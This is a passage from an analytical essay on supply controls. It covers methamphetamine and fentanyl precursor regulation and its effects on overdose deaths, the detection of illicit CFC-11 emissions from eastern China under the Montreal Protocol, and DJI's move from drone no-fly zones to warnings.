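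*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured what happened next. *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* (Pollack) points out that the data come from California.

| Measure | Largest change | Time to return to about the old level |
|---|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | 18 months |
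| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% | 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | 18 months |

Use of the drug among people the police arrested also fell, by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property crime or violence.

This was a large effect, and it faded quickly. If hospital admissions fell by half at once and then recovered steadily over 18 months, the total avoided would equal about four and a half months of ordinary admissions. That is worthwhile for a few seizures, but it is the kind of delay the futility view predicts.

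The three American companies may not deserve all the credit. The DEA was cutting off foreign supplies during the same period, and *The Oregonian* counted about 200 tons that officials blocked or seized in the 18 months ending in 1995. A before-and-after study of one market cannot separate the effects of the two campaigns. The broader finding, that precursor controls can disrupt a drug market, has more support. Giommoni's *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* reviews twelve studies of controls on ingredients for heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine, and reports lower purity and less demand for treatment and hospital care. However, the same research team led all twelve studies, so they are not independent confirmations.

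Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*, attributed the success of 1995 to a highly concentrated supply of ingredients. They doubted that anyone could repeat it for drugs with more scattered sources. Later events suggest that methamphetamine's sources were about to become more scattered.

### Limits on buying cold medicine

Once the companies selling tablets in bulk were gone, small producers bought or stole cold medicine from ordinary shops. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales, and a federal law extended similar rules nationwide in 2006. Shops had to keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, limit how much each customer could buy, check identification and record names. Pharmacies in many states later began sharing these records through an electronic system, according to Pharmacy Times (2015).

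Because states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg could compare those that already had limits with those that did not have them yet. Their basic equation was

*Y*ₛₜ = *β* × *OTC*ₛₜ + *α*ₛ + *γ*ₜ + *ε*ₛₜ

Here *Y*ₛₜ is, for example, the number of laboratories that police found in state *s* in month *t*, and *OTC*ₛₜ is 0 before the state's limits on over-the-counter sales and 1 afterwards. The term *α*ₛ accounts for lasting differences between states, *γ*ₜ for anything that affected the whole country that month, and *ε*ₛₜ for chance. The coefficient *β* is the estimated effect of the limits. With a separate trend added for each state, *β* was about −5 laboratories a month, a drop of 36% from the average of 13.9 before the limits.

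The comparison was necessary because the national count had started falling before most of the laws took effect. By 2007 police were finding less than half as many laboratories as before 2004, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have treated the whole decline as an effect of the laws. The count may also understate the decline, because some police forces used the shops' records to decide which homes to visit and so may have found a larger share of the remaining laboratories.

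Small laboratories declined most in number. The number that could make less than two ounces at a time fell by 32%, and the number that could make two to eight ounces fell by 54%. The estimated drop for larger laboratories was 22%, which could have been due to chance. Weighting laboratories by size, Dobkin and colleagues estimated that production capacity within a state fell by about 26%.

Consumption did not measurably change. Neither the share of workers who failed drug tests nor the share of hospital patients with amphetamines in their records fell. The price stayed close to $49 a gram, and purity, if anything, rose slightly.

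This is less surprising than it sounds, because the DEA estimated that small domestic laboratories supplied only about 35% of American methamphetamine in 2004, and over half probably came from Mexico. Cutting a 35% share by 26% removes only about 9% of the supply, even if nobody replaces it. Drug tests are also a crude measure of how much people take. A test usually detects methamphetamine for three to five days, and halving the dose shortens that by only nine to twelve hours. The laws could have led some people to take a little less without the tests detecting it, but they clearly didn't lead many people to stop.

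### From American kitchens to Mexico

The DEA recorded 17,834 laboratory reports in 2004, 12,619 in 2005 and 7,347 in 2006, according to The Washington Times (2007). By then, much larger laboratories in Mexico were taking over the market. Their operators had never bought ingredients at American pharmacies, so the new limits did not affect them.

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the number of home laboratory incidents fell through 2007 and then rose again as small producers changed how they got and used the medicine. Groups of people went from shop to shop, each buying less than the limit. Oregon went further and required a prescription in 2006, as did Mississippi in 2010 (Cunningham, Callaghan and colleagues, *Changing over-the-counter ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products to prescription only*).

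Mexico restricted imports of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2008 and 2009, which briefly helped American home producers by reducing their competition. But the large Mexican producers soon switched to starting materials that do not come from cold medicine. Many more chemical companies can supply these materials, so the nine factories were no longer a chokepoint.

Governments are still adding substitute chemicals to the control lists. In 2024 they scheduled 16 more precursors of amphetamine-type stimulants, according to INCB (2025). All 16 belong to two families of closely related compounds, which suggests that governments now try to list the likely next variants before traffickers adopt them.

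Over twenty years, the harm from methamphetamine did not stay below its earlier trend. Death certificates linked the drug to nearly 1,000 American deaths in 2005, a figure Dobkin and colleagues consider far too low. By the early 2020s, more than 30,000 deaths a year involved methamphetamine or similar stimulants, often together with fentanyl. The controls neither caused nor prevented this increase.

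American home laboratories eventually became rare. The sales limits contributed, though by the late 2010s Mexican methamphetamine was so cheap and pure that few people had a reason to make their own. Whatever the cause, the decline was a real gain, since home laboratories start fires, leave toxic waste and poison the children who live in them. Moving production to Mexico therefore benefited American households, even though displacement is usually a reason to discount a rule. It also left Mexico with bigger laboratories and richer criminal organisations.

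The sales limits also led many manufacturers to replace pseudoephedrine with another decongestant, phenylephrine, so that they could keep their products on open shelves. Most customers then bought the phenylephrine version, which had become the default without anyone choosing it on its merits, like the weak ciphers left over from the encryption controls. In 2023 a panel of FDA advisers concluded unanimously that phenylephrine does not work at the usual dose when swallowed.

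### Fentanyl and its ingredients

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use for severe pain. It is so potent that less than ten tons of the pure drug would probably satisfy the illegal American opioid market for a year. Three tons of a precursor is therefore a large seizure, but traffickers need to get very little past customs.

At first, Americans could order fentanyl from China by mail. Chinese law listed banned drugs one at a time, so a chemist could make a legal version by altering the molecule slightly. In May 2019, after pressure from the first Trump administration, China began controlling all fentanyl-related substances as a class. The new rule covered anything with the defined structure, including versions nobody had made yet.

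Direct shipments fell sharply, and Mexican criminal groups made fentanyl from Chinese precursors instead. *What Drove Down America's Fentanyl Deaths?* describes the same sequence. The class-wide rule closed the loophole it targeted, but it could not stop the trade because Chinese suppliers could sell precursors instead of the finished drug.

The next rounds resembled the American laws on cold medicine. Governments scheduled two fentanyl precursors in 2017, three more in 2022 and another two in 2024. Each time, some traffickers moved to chemicals not yet on the list. China took until September 2024 to control the three scheduled in 2022.

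Governments could in principle control precursors as a class too, but this would be much more disruptive, because controls further up the supply chain interrupt more lawful trade. Almost nobody outside medicine and research needs a substance that resembles fentanyl, whereas the simple chemicals used to make it have many industrial buyers. Inkstick describes a legal difficulty as well, comparing fentanyl with a heroin case that American and Chinese police investigated together in 2003. The police knew they could act in that case because heroin was illegal in both countries. A Chinese company that sells an unscheduled chemical to a Mexican buyer may not have broken any Chinese law.

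### Did a shortage cut overdose deaths?

American overdose deaths began to fall quickly in mid-2023. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* reports that deaths involving opioids fell from 79,002 in 2023 to 53,772 in 2024, with an early, incomplete count of 39,931 for 2025. If precursor controls caused much of this decline, they saved far more lives than they did in 1995.

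*Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Humphreys, Caulkins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a major disruption in the fentanyl trade, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions", explains a substantial part of the fall in opioid deaths. Two of the team, Caulkins and Reuter, set out the evidence in *What's behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?*. The purity of fentanyl powder dropped in the second half of 2023 after rising for several years. Counterfeit pills contained less fentanyl, and police seized less of it even though they were looking hard. Reddit users began to write about a "drought".

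Overdose deaths also fell in Canada, which a shortage of Chinese ingredients would affect but a change in American treatment policy would not. According to the Washington Examiner's *Reduced fentanyl supply likely contributed to drop in US overdoses*, the DEA reported in 2025 that Mexican cartels seemed to be having trouble getting some precursors because Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling them.

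The drop in deaths began several months before China resumed drug cooperation with the United States, which weakens the case that Chinese action caused it. China had suspended that cooperation in August 2022, during a dispute over Taiwan, and resumed it only after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. *Foreign Policy Outcomes Can Be Hard to Measure. This One Isn't* (Prescott, 2026) credits policy and diplomacy for the drop. The November agreement may have prolonged the decline, but it cannot have started it. Chinese authorities may have acted earlier for their own reasons, or suppliers may have reacted to American prosecutions.

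*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) challenges the statistics by comparing the DEA's national purity figures with deaths in four regions. If purer fentanyl kills more people, deaths should have risen while purity was rising.

| | July 2022 to September 2023 | October 2023 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl purity, national | 12.8% to 25.8% | 24.7% to 11.2% |
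| Monthly death rate, Northeast | −20% | −49% |
| Monthly death rate, Midwest | −45% | −48% |
| Monthly death rate, South | −15% | −47% |
| Monthly death rate, West | +9% | −44% |

In the first period purity doubled, yet deaths fell everywhere except the West. In the second, purity and deaths fell together, but many other things were also changing as the pandemic receded. Dasgupta and colleagues showed how misleading parallel trends can be by comparing deaths with inflation and consumer confidence, which have no direct effect on overdoses. Both were more closely associated with deaths than purity was in the original study, where the correlation was only 0.37.

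Some of the apparent rise and fall in purity may come from a change in what the DEA tested. In 2023 and 2024 the agency concentrated on large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer than what people buy on the street.

If the purity figures are unreliable, they are poor evidence both that weaker fentanyl reduced deaths and that deaths fell while fentanyl was getting stronger, which is the critique's main result. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that purity may have fallen in particular places and that this may have saved lives there. They dispute only that one national shortage is enough to explain the fall in deaths.

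The argument for a shortage then has to rest on evidence independent of the DEA's samples. The methadone study provides some, as it found falling concentrations of fentanyl in the urine of people entering treatment, although the cause could be weaker drugs or people taking less of them. The Canadian evidence is mixed. Deaths in Toronto peaked in late 2020 or early 2021, but fentanyl there stayed strong until early 2024, so a shortage cannot explain why deaths first began to fall.

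Other explanations for the fall in overdose deaths focus on changes among the people at risk. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites survey estimates that the number of Americans with an opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019, as doctors prescribed fewer opioids. A 2022 model, published before any reports of a fentanyl drought, predicted that deaths would peak in 2023. Many of the people at highest risk had already died. Those who remained had better access to treatment and to naloxone, which reverses an overdose, and more of them smoked fentanyl instead of injecting it.

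A shortage probably contributed to the drop after October 2023, since seizures, pills, users' reports and urine tests all indicate one, and the drop was similar in every American region. But much of the country was already seeing a decline before then. How much China contributed to the shortage is more speculative, because nobody outside the trade can see who stopped selling what.

The length of the decline is also puzzling. Traffickers replaced the supplies they lost in 1995 within 18 months, but opioid deaths were still falling in 2025, two years after the supposed shock. The Partnership to End Addiction notes that Vangelov and colleagues cannot say why the effect has not worn off. India also exports precursors to Mexico, according to NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills*, so traffickers there have an alternative source. Either China kept up the pressure unusually well, or much of the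 continuing decline is unrelated to supply.

### The permits of 2025 and 2026

China has since made its cooperation more formal, usually around the time of a summit. President Trump imposed tariffs on Chinese goods over fentanyl in early 2025 and halved them after meeting President Xi in South Korea that October. In November, China began to require permits to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada. It added three chemicals in May 2026, after the presidents' second meeting, held in Beijing, and two more in September, days before their third, according to the Associated Press' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

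These permits cannot have caused a fall in deaths that began in 2023, and it is too early to know whether they have helped sustain it. They do give Chinese officials a legal reason to refuse a sale, which officials previously lacked for many chemicals. But the arrangement is part of a trade bargain and could lapse quickly, as earlier cooperation did when China suspended it in 2022.

Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026) reports that exporters need export permits for the 18 chemicals only when they ship to those three countries. A separate list of 41 chemicals applies to Myanmar, Laos and Afghanistan, and shipments elsewhere need no such permit. A trafficker could therefore route the goods through a country that neither list covers. Mexican methamphetamine producers got ephedrine this way in the 1990s, from India and China by way of the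 United Arab Emirates, the Netherlands, Germany and Guatemala.

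## The Montreal Protocol and illicit CFC-11 production in eastern China

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that are nonflammable and not poisonous to people. Manufacturers used them for decades to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, clean electronics and form the bubbles in insulating foam. The chemical stability that makes CFCs safe to handle also lets them drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from most of that light. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because each round of reactions leaves it free to start another.

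The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country eventually joined, limits the production and consumption of ozone-depleting gases such as CFC-11. It is a safety requirement, so a follower that violates it adds to the damage but does not cancel the cuts made elsewhere.

An earlier round of rules had covered only one use of CFCs, and only in some countries. Emissions of CFC-11, one of the most widely used CFCs, reached about 350,000 tonnes in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that CFCs destroy ozone. The United States and several European countries then banned CFC-11 in aerosol sprays, and emissions fell below 300,000 tonnes. By 1987 they were back to about 350,000 tonnes because manufacturers were using more CFC-11 in foam and refrigeration, according to Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*.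 Emissions would presumably have been even higher without the aerosol bans, but judged by the total alone, the bans would have seemed futile.

### Why DuPont changed sides

The CFC industry had few enough producers to negotiate with. In the mid-1980s, five companies made all of America's CFCs, and about a dozen in Europe and Japan made most of the rest of the world's. DuPont produced about half of the American output and a quarter of the world's.

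DuPont had fought regulation for more than a decade. Around 1980 it largely stopped looking for substitutes, because no customer would pay more for a new chemical while CFCs were cheap and legal. In September 1986 it announced its support for an international limit. In March 1988, days after a scientific panel led by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning, it promised to stop making CFCs.

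Several things had changed. Scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. An environmental group had sued to make the US government act, and a US rule that didn't cover European rivals would have been worse for DuPont than a treaty that covered everyone. CFCs brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, and a large chemical company could expect to profit from more expensive substitutes. People still disagree about how much each reason mattered. Together they gave DuPont, the leading producer, an interest in binding its competitors, similar to that of the DNA suppliers who now want Congress to make screening compulsory.

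### How the treaty reached later producers

Developing countries made and used few CFCs in 1987, but China and India were expanding production, and hundreds of millions of people there did not yet own a refrigerator. A treaty that bound only the existing producers would not have limited this growth.

The Protocol gave developing countries more time to comply. The first version required industrial countries to halve their consumption of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person wait another ten years. Later amendments turned the cut into a ban, which took effect in 1996 for industrial countries and in 2010 for developing ones. For 14 years, factories in developing countries could legally make CFCs that the former leading producers could not.

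From 1991, industrial countries also paid for the change through the Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of converting or closing factories. The Fund has approved more than $4 billion. China received $150 million to shut down its CFC production and about $54 million to phase CFC-11 out of its foam industry, and it officially ended nearly all production in 2007, ahead of the deadline.

Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol faced trade bans. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members or, later, sell to them, and they agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it complied with the protocol's limits. A country that hoped to profit by staying out would therefore have had few places to sell. The threat seems to have helped persuade some exporting countries, including South Korea, to join.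 The bans worked like the FDA's control over the American medicine market, except that they closed nearly all the large markets at once.

Each member has to report its production, imports and exports every year. These reports come from governments, so their accuracy is limited by what each government knows about its own factories.

Smugglers committed the first serious violations of the protocol. When production for the American market ended at the start of 1996, millions of cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, a related gas. Russian, Chinese and Indian factories were still making it, and American taxes had pushed up the legal price. Smugglers brought in thousands of tonnes a year, often labelled as recycled gas, which remained legal. In 1997 the members agreed to require licences for imports and exports, and industrial countries helped pay Russia to close its factories. Demand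 also fell as old cars were scrapped. Drivers did not care which gas cooled their cars, so the market never regenerated, unlike illegal drug markets, which stay supplied because production moves elsewhere when it is suppressed.

### From air samples to emissions

By 2010 reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero. The gas was still escaping from the *bank*, the CFC-11 that had been made but had not yet leaked out, mostly in old insulating foam. As the bank emptied, emissions should have fallen every year.

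Two independent networks have measured CFC-11 in remote places since the 1970s, so nobody has to rely on the members' reports. Air trapped in old polar snow contains essentially none of the gas, which rules out volcanoes or any other large natural source. The average concentration peaked at about 265 parts per trillion (ppt) around 1994 and fell by about 2 ppt a year from 2002 to 2012. After that the decline slowed by roughly half, as Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. Montzka, a chemist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), told reporters it was the most surprising observation of his 27-year career, according to Big Think's *Scientists shocked by massive emissions of a banned, ozone-destroying chemical*.

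A concentration becomes an emission estimate through simple bookkeeping. If *G* is the total amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere and *τ* is its average lifetime there, sunlight destroys about *G*/*τ* a year. Annual emissions *E* must make up the difference between this loss and the observed change:

*E* = d*G*/d*t* + *G*/*τ*

Chipperfield and colleagues calculate that releasing 100,000 tonnes raises the average concentration by 4.3 ppt, or about 23,000 tonnes per ppt. The table applies the formula to rounded averages, using the 57.5-year lifetime in Montzka's main calculation. Amounts are in thousands of tonnes.

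| | 2002–2012 | 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Average concentration | 246 ppt | 230 ppt |
| Amount in the atmosphere (*G*) | 5,720 | 5,350 |
| Destroyed each year (*G*/*τ*) | 100 | 93 |
| Change each year (d*G*/d*t*) | −47 | −26 |
| Emissions each year (*E*) | 53 | 67 |

Montzka and colleagues used a fuller model that treats the two hemispheres and the stratosphere separately. It gave 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 for 2014–2016, a rise of 13,000 ± 5,000. (The ranges here are one standard deviation, so the true value has about a one in three chance of lying outside them.)

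The lifetime could be anywhere from 43 to 67 years, so the record shows changes in emissions much more reliably than their level. With a lifetime of 52 years, for example, both figures in the bottom row go up by about 10, but the gap between them is still 14.

Unusual winds are a harder problem because they change how fast air that has lost its CFC-11 returns from the stratosphere, which can look like new emissions. Montzka and colleagues at first said that winds might explain up to half of the rise. A later correction, using two three-dimensional atmospheric models, left the estimate at 13,000 tonnes but widened the uncertainty to 7,000 tonnes.

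Winds could not easily explain the other evidence. Air takes about a year to mix between the hemispheres, so a source in the north raises concentrations there first. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between north and south grew from 1.8 ppt in 2012 to 2.9 ppt in 2014–2017. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia had risen and fallen together every autumn since 2009, but CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012.

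The demolition of old buildings full of foam might have explained the increase lawfully, but only if the share of the bank escaping each year had doubled in about 15 years. The United States had an older stock of foam and should have been among the first places to see such an increase, but its emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

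### The foam makers

Within two months, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had found people who admitted using CFC-11. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) presents evidence from 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces that used it to make insulating foam. Traders told investigators that most of the industry did the same. Some companies made their own CFC-11, and others bought it from factories whose locations they would not disclose. EIA also heard that CFC-11 was easy to export because suppliers could blend it into polyol, a liquid ingredient of the foam.

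Manufacturers said they used CFC-11 because it made better foam and cost less than the legal alternative, HCFC-141b. PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use* (2018) reports a price difference of about $150 a tonne. It also describes companies that kept some HCFC-141b in stock for appearances and producers that moved to avoid inspectors.

The claim about "most of the industry" needs some caution, because traders who break a rule have reason to say that everyone breaks it, and EIA had chosen whom to approach. Laboratory tests later confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated, which shows that the practice existed but not how common it was.

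### Tracing the plumes

Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show which province the CFC-11 came from. In 2019, a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol published results from two closer stations, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma in southern Japan.

Most of the time, a station like Gosan measures clean background air. When the wind blows from an industrial area, the concentration jumps for some hours or days. These jumps had been about the same size from 2008 to 2012 and then became larger. Researchers can run a weather model to work out where each parcel of air had been, and hence how strongly a measurement would respond to a source in each square of the map. In simplified form,

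*c* − *b* = *s*₁*e*₁ + *s*₂*e*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*e*ₙ

where *c* is the measured concentration, *b* the background, *e*ᵢ the emissions from square *i*, and *s*ᵢ the sensitivity to that square. One measurement cannot separate the squares, but thousands of them taken under different winds can narrow things down. Since many different maps would still fit the data, the calculation starts from a plausible guess and adjusts it until the predicted jumps agree with the measured ones, allowing for errors in both.

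Four research groups did the calculation separately, using two weather models, because the choice of model can affect the answer. All four found that the source was in eastern China, where annual emissions had risen by 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes, roughly doubling. The largest increase was in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The groups found no significant increase in western Japan or Korea. The team describes its work in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*.

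A later revision widened the range to ±4,000 tonnes, so the estimate is not overwhelming evidence by itself. Separate measurements from Taiwan, analysed by a different method, support it with an estimate of 7,000 ± 5,000 tonnes. Old foam also fails to explain the emissions, because eastern China emitted about 56,000 tonnes between 2014 and 2017, more than the estimated 54,000 tonnes in the entire country's bank in 2013.

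The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* acknowledges that the air measurements could not identify the industry responsible. EIA had found foam makers using CFC-11 but could not measure total emissions, so the case against them required both EIA's findings and the air measurements.

### The fall in 2018 and 2019

China began an inspection campaign in 2018 and closed some illegal plants. According to EIA, the government and the industry also considered investing in alternatives and requiring sales contracts to name the blowing agent. In November 2018 the parties to the Protocol asked their scientific panel for the report that Chipperfield and colleagues later wrote.

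Two studies published in February 2021, which that report summarises, found that world emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise. By late 2019 the concentration was dropping by 1% a year, the fastest rate since regular measurements began. The pandemic cannot explain the fall, because it had not yet started. The table compares the rise and the fall, in thousands of tonnes a year.

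| | World | Eastern China | Published share for eastern China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise, 2008–2012 to 2014–2017 | 13 ± 7 | 7 ± 4 | 60 ± 40% |
| Fall, to 2019 | 18 ± 6 | 10 ± 3 | 60 ± 30% |

(The world's fall is measured from 2018, and eastern China's from its 2014–2017 average.)

Production of CFC-11 in eastern China may have started to decline a year or more before anyone outside the trade knew about it, so the scientists' discovery and the inspections that followed may not explain the whole fall. Factories that make CFC-11 usually release some CFC-12 and some carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for both. In eastern China, emissions of CFC-12 dropped sharply after 2016 and those of carbon tetrachloride around 2017. Stricter inspections of polluting factories of all kinds in those years could be the reason. Chinese inspectors also found far less illegal production than the air measurements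 implied. The publicity and the later inspections probably ended a trade that was already shrinking, and may have stopped it from recovering.

The damage was small because the violation was short. At its peak, the increase was less than 4% of the world's CFC-11 emissions in 1987. Chipperfield and colleagues put the total excess up to 2019 at between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes, a wide range because nobody knows how fast the old foam would have leaked anyway. They expect the excess to delay the ozone layer's return to its 1980 condition by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. An earlier assessment calculated that if emissions had stayed at 67,000 tonnes a year, ozone-destroying chlorine would have taken about 7 years longer to return to its 1980 level in the middle latitudes and 20 years longer near the poles.

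Most of the illegal CFC-11 probably went into foam that is now inside walls and appliances, where inspectors can do little about it. The bank of CFC-11 stored in eastern China may have grown by 46,000 to 112,000 tonnes, and it will keep leaking and causing harm for decades.

### What the stations miss

Sources outside eastern China may account for about 40% of the rise, but nobody has located them. India was probably not a major source, since aircraft measurements in 2016 put its total emissions at only about 1,700 tonnes a year. A monitoring station can generally locate emissions only within about 1,000 kilometres, and only if it takes samples often. Eastern China happened to be upwind of two good stations, but there are too few to cover South America, most of Africa and large parts of Asia. An illegal factory in those regions would still affect the world average, but investigators would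 not know where to look.

Monitoring coverage may be getting worse. The World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the ability to track ozone's long-term recovery was disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

Recent evidence about Chinese compliance is encouraging. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that China's emissions of this gas have continued to fall, and provides previously missing estimates based on air measurements for the period after 2020. This is indirect evidence about CFC-11, since a careful manufacturer can make CFC-11 without producing much CFC-12. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), due at the end of the year, should give a fuller account of the controlled gases.

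The size of the ozone hole is a poor indicator of whether anyone is violating the Montreal Protocol. In September 2026 the hole reached 10.5 million square miles, its largest size in a decade, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), but NOAA (2026) attributes the greater ozone loss to weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

Legal production now appears to be a larger problem than illegal production. The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as raw material, or *feedstock*, for other products. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators assumed only 0.5% of this material would escape. The study projects that 3.6% will escape from 2024 to 2100 if nothing changes. This could delay recovery in the middle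 latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. That is several times the global delay from the illegal CFC-11. But the monitoring that the Protocol relies on also revealed the mistake, and the members can amend the treaty, as they did in 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes for CFCs that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate.

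### Substitutes and a gas that leaves a trace

Sceptics regard the Protocol as a poor guide to other technologies, because CFCs had affordable substitutes and are easy to detect from far away.

The substitutes were partly a result of regulation, since DuPont had shelved its research when regulation looked unlikely and resumed it when regulation looked likely. But the Chinese foam makers went back to CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the substitutes. The treaty may have encouraged them to switch back. Its limits on HCFCs, the family that includes HCFC-141b, began to apply to developing countries in 2013, the same year that CFC-11 emissions rose. Still, a saving of $150 a tonne is a weak incentive compared with the profits from fentanyl, and a government can suppress a trade more easily when customers have a tolerable alternative.

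CFC-11 is unusually easy to detect. It lasts about half a century in the air, spreads around the world and has no natural source. An extra 13,000 tonnes changes the average concentration by about 0.6 ppt a year, and the monitoring network can measure that average to within 0.1 or 0.2 ppt. Hardly any other product leaves a measurable trace thousands of kilometres from where it was made. Copies of the encryption program PGP, for example, left no such trace. Without the atmospheric measurements, the protocol's members would have had only their own reports, which put CFC-11 production at nearly zero throughout.

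Detection alone would not have been enough. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide precisely at Mauna Loa since 1958, yet emissions have grown enormously. Even for CFC-11, the first published report of rising emissions came five years after the rise began. Only the Chinese government could close the factories, and it had accepted about $200 million from the other members to end the production and use of the chemical.

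## DJI geofencing and Remote ID against open-source drone firmware

Unlike illegal CFC-11, which left a trace in the air, a small drone leaves nothing behind when it lands, and its pilot may be a kilometre away. Manufacturers and governments have therefore tried to put safeguards in the drone itself. *Geofencing* software compares a drone's position with a map and warns the pilot or blocks flight near places such as airports. *Remote ID*, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a "digital license plate", broadcasts a drone's identity and position by radio during flight.

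Both features usually depend on a drone's *firmware*, the built-in software that reads its sensors and adjusts its motors to keep it steady. Most people fly with the firmware that came with their drone, so a company that sells most drones largely decides which safeguards people have.

The leading producer of consumer drones is DJI, of Shenzhen, China. Godoy and Freifeld called it the world's largest drone maker in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (August 2026). Estimates of its share of consumer sales depend on what is counted but are usually well over half. DJI also clearly leads the US market for crop-spraying drones, according to AgFunderNews' *DJI appeal sets stage for legal showdown*.

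DJI adopted geofencing voluntarily, whereas American law now requires Remote ID. This lets us compare a default that depends on one company's choice with one that every manufacturer must provide.

### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI introduced geofencing in 2013, when consumer drones were new and few countries had detailed rules for them. As of 2015, the drone found its position by GPS and compared it with a map of no-fly zones. If the drone was in or near one, the app warned the pilot, and the drone would not enter the restricted airspace (Fortune, 2015).

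Many flight restrictions last only a few hours, so a geofence needs current data as well as a map of airports. In 2015 a drone crashed into the stands during a match at the US Open tennis tournament. At the time, DJI was working with Airmap, a company that sold airspace data, to add the FAA's temporary restrictions, such as those over stadiums during events. DJI planned to send the new system to its American and European customers that December as a "mandatory" update.

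Some competitors copied DJI's geofencing, and the American company 3D Robotics had already added its own version. But Autel, a Chinese rival, later advertised drones without forced geofencing. Pilots with permission to fly in a restricted area had good reason to want one, since DJI's map could block a lawful flight.

### From no-fly zones to warnings

DJI began replacing the barriers with warnings in January 2024, in Britain and several European Union countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June. The change reached the United States on 13 January 2025, and the rest of the European Union the same month, according to DJI (2025). American pilots now see the FAA's map, with the former no-fly zones marked as "enhanced warning zones". The app still warns pilots near controlled airspace but no longer prevents them from flying there.

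In a second statement that week, DJI gave several reasons. Regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight, and in more than ten years none had required geofencing. They had chosen Remote ID, training and quick online approvals instead. DJI's zones also did not always match the FAA's, which confused pilots. And someone with instant FAA approval to fly near an airport still had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to unlock the zone, which could delay a rescue team.

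The complaint about delays is convincing for professional users, but it doesn't explain why DJI removed the barriers for everyone. DJI could have unlocked zones automatically for pilots with FAA approval and kept them closed to others, though this would have required a reliable link to the FAA's system. DJI also said, without giving figures, that there was no evidence of increased risk in Europe after the change.

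Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, called the decision a remarkable shift and expected it to matter most for pilots who knew little about airspace rules. A default can protect these casual users because they don't intend to break the rules but might never check a map.

Some people suspected DJI was reacting to American threats to ban its products. DJI denied this and said it had planned to make the change months earlier. It had removed the barriers in Europe a year before, without facing a comparable ban there, which supports its denial.

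Both sides cite a collision near Los Angeles. On 9 January 2025, a DJI drone hit a Super Scooper, a water-dropping plane that was fighting the Palisades wildfire. The drone made a hole in the wing, and the plane needed repairs before it could fly again. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) suggested that the accident cast doubt on whether some pilots can follow the rules without a barrier.

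But the collision happened four days before DJI's American update took effect, so the update cannot have caused it. The old system was also supposed to recognise temporary restrictions for emergencies such as wildfires, according to Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones*. The pilot's lawyers said he had relied on the geofencing and that it had failed. Geofencing can enforce a temporary restriction only if somebody has added the restriction to the map and the drone has received the updated map.

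The accident therefore shows that DJI's barriers were unreliable in emergencies, and perhaps that they made some pilots careless. Nobody recorded how many dangerous flights the barriers prevented at airports, where the map rarely changed, and the accident provides little evidence about that number.

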